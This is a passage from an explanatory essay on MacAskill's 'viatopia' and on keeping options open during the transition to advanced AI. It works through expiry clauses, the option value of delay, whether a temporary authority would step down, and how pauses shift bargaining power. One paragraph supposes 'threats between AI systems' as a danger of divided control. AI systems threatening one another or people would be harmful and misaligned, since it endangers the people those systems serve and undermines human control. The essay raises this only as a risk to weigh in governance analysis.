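- *Delay lock-in.* Countries could agree to limits on computing power that slow the development of artificial general intelligence, or to a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.
- *Make rules expire.* Major treaties, such as those on the rights of digital minds, would lapse unless governments renewed them.
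- *Encourage moral reflection.* People would have time, and perhaps help from AI, to examine their values before anything became permanent.

MacAskill combines these ideas in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a state of society on course for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will help. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection" he and Ord have proposed, a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity works out what the most flourishing society would be.

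MacAskill's viatopia approach is to seek things that would be useful whatever a society wanted, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. People who instead aim for a specific utopia usually turn out to be mistaken about what is good, and Plato's *Republic* is an example. People who only solve the most urgent problem have no way to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone noticed them.

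Option value is the value of being able to decide later, and the worked example shows how large it might be. Suppose the person could wait until they knew which of the three views was right. Compared with choosing concentration today, waiting would gain 0.094 on average, because there is a 20% chance that concentration is a serious mistake. Compared with choosing diffusion today, it would gain only 0.012, because the two options differ little in value under the view on which diffusion is a mistake. If the delay itself did more than 0.012 of harm, waiting would therefore be worse than choosing diffusion today.

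### Who holds the option, and whom delay helps

Control of AI is easier to loosen than to tighten, because a government can release a guarded model later but cannot recall a public one. Temporarily concentrating control therefore seems to be the cautious choice.

But the government, not humanity as a whole, would hold the option, and might never use it. Suppose a temporary authority is worth 0.9 if it gives up power on schedule and 0.4 if it entrenches itself, while diffusion is worth 0.7. The authority is the better choice only if it is more than 60% likely to step down. Because rulers can use one term to secure the next, an expiry date is of little use unless someone else can enforce it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made the same objection to keeping open the option of not settling space, which they argued has little value if indifferent people end up in control.

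Dividing control among several actors protects the option from any one of them, since the others can object when a term expires. It also brings back some of the dangers of rivalry, including races to strike first and threats between AI systems, which is why the coalition in the example has an 11% chance of disorder. If that chance were 20%, with the extra nine points taken from the chance of a good future, the coalition would be worth 0.83 on the total view, less than either alternative.

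Delay can also favour one side. In the bargaining model, the side that would do better without an agreement gets a better deal. Suppose two equally powerful countries are dividing benefits worth 100. If both get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution gives each 50. If the status quo is worth 40 to one of them and nothing to the other, the first gets 70 and the second gets 30. A pause in AI development would therefore improve the bargaining position of whichever side was better off during it. A temporary ban on claiming resources in space could also favour whoever was strongest when it ended. Weaker countries might do better with an early treaty that guaranteed them a share.

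Moral views disagree about waiting. A total utilitarian would accept a ten-year delay for a tiny gain in safety, but many people alive today would die in that time. On a suffering-focused view, material abundance and advanced technology are not clearly useful, because they would make it easier to fill space with minds that suffer. Viatopia is therefore a compromise among views that mostly want humanity to have a long future, and it appeals less to people who doubt that humanity should have one.

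Finally, viatopia needs to be stable, and MacAskill wants its institutions to be hard to overturn. That is in tension with expiry clauses. A charter that members can easily end gives little protection against a leader who wants to end it early, but making it impossible to end would lock in its writers' judgement.
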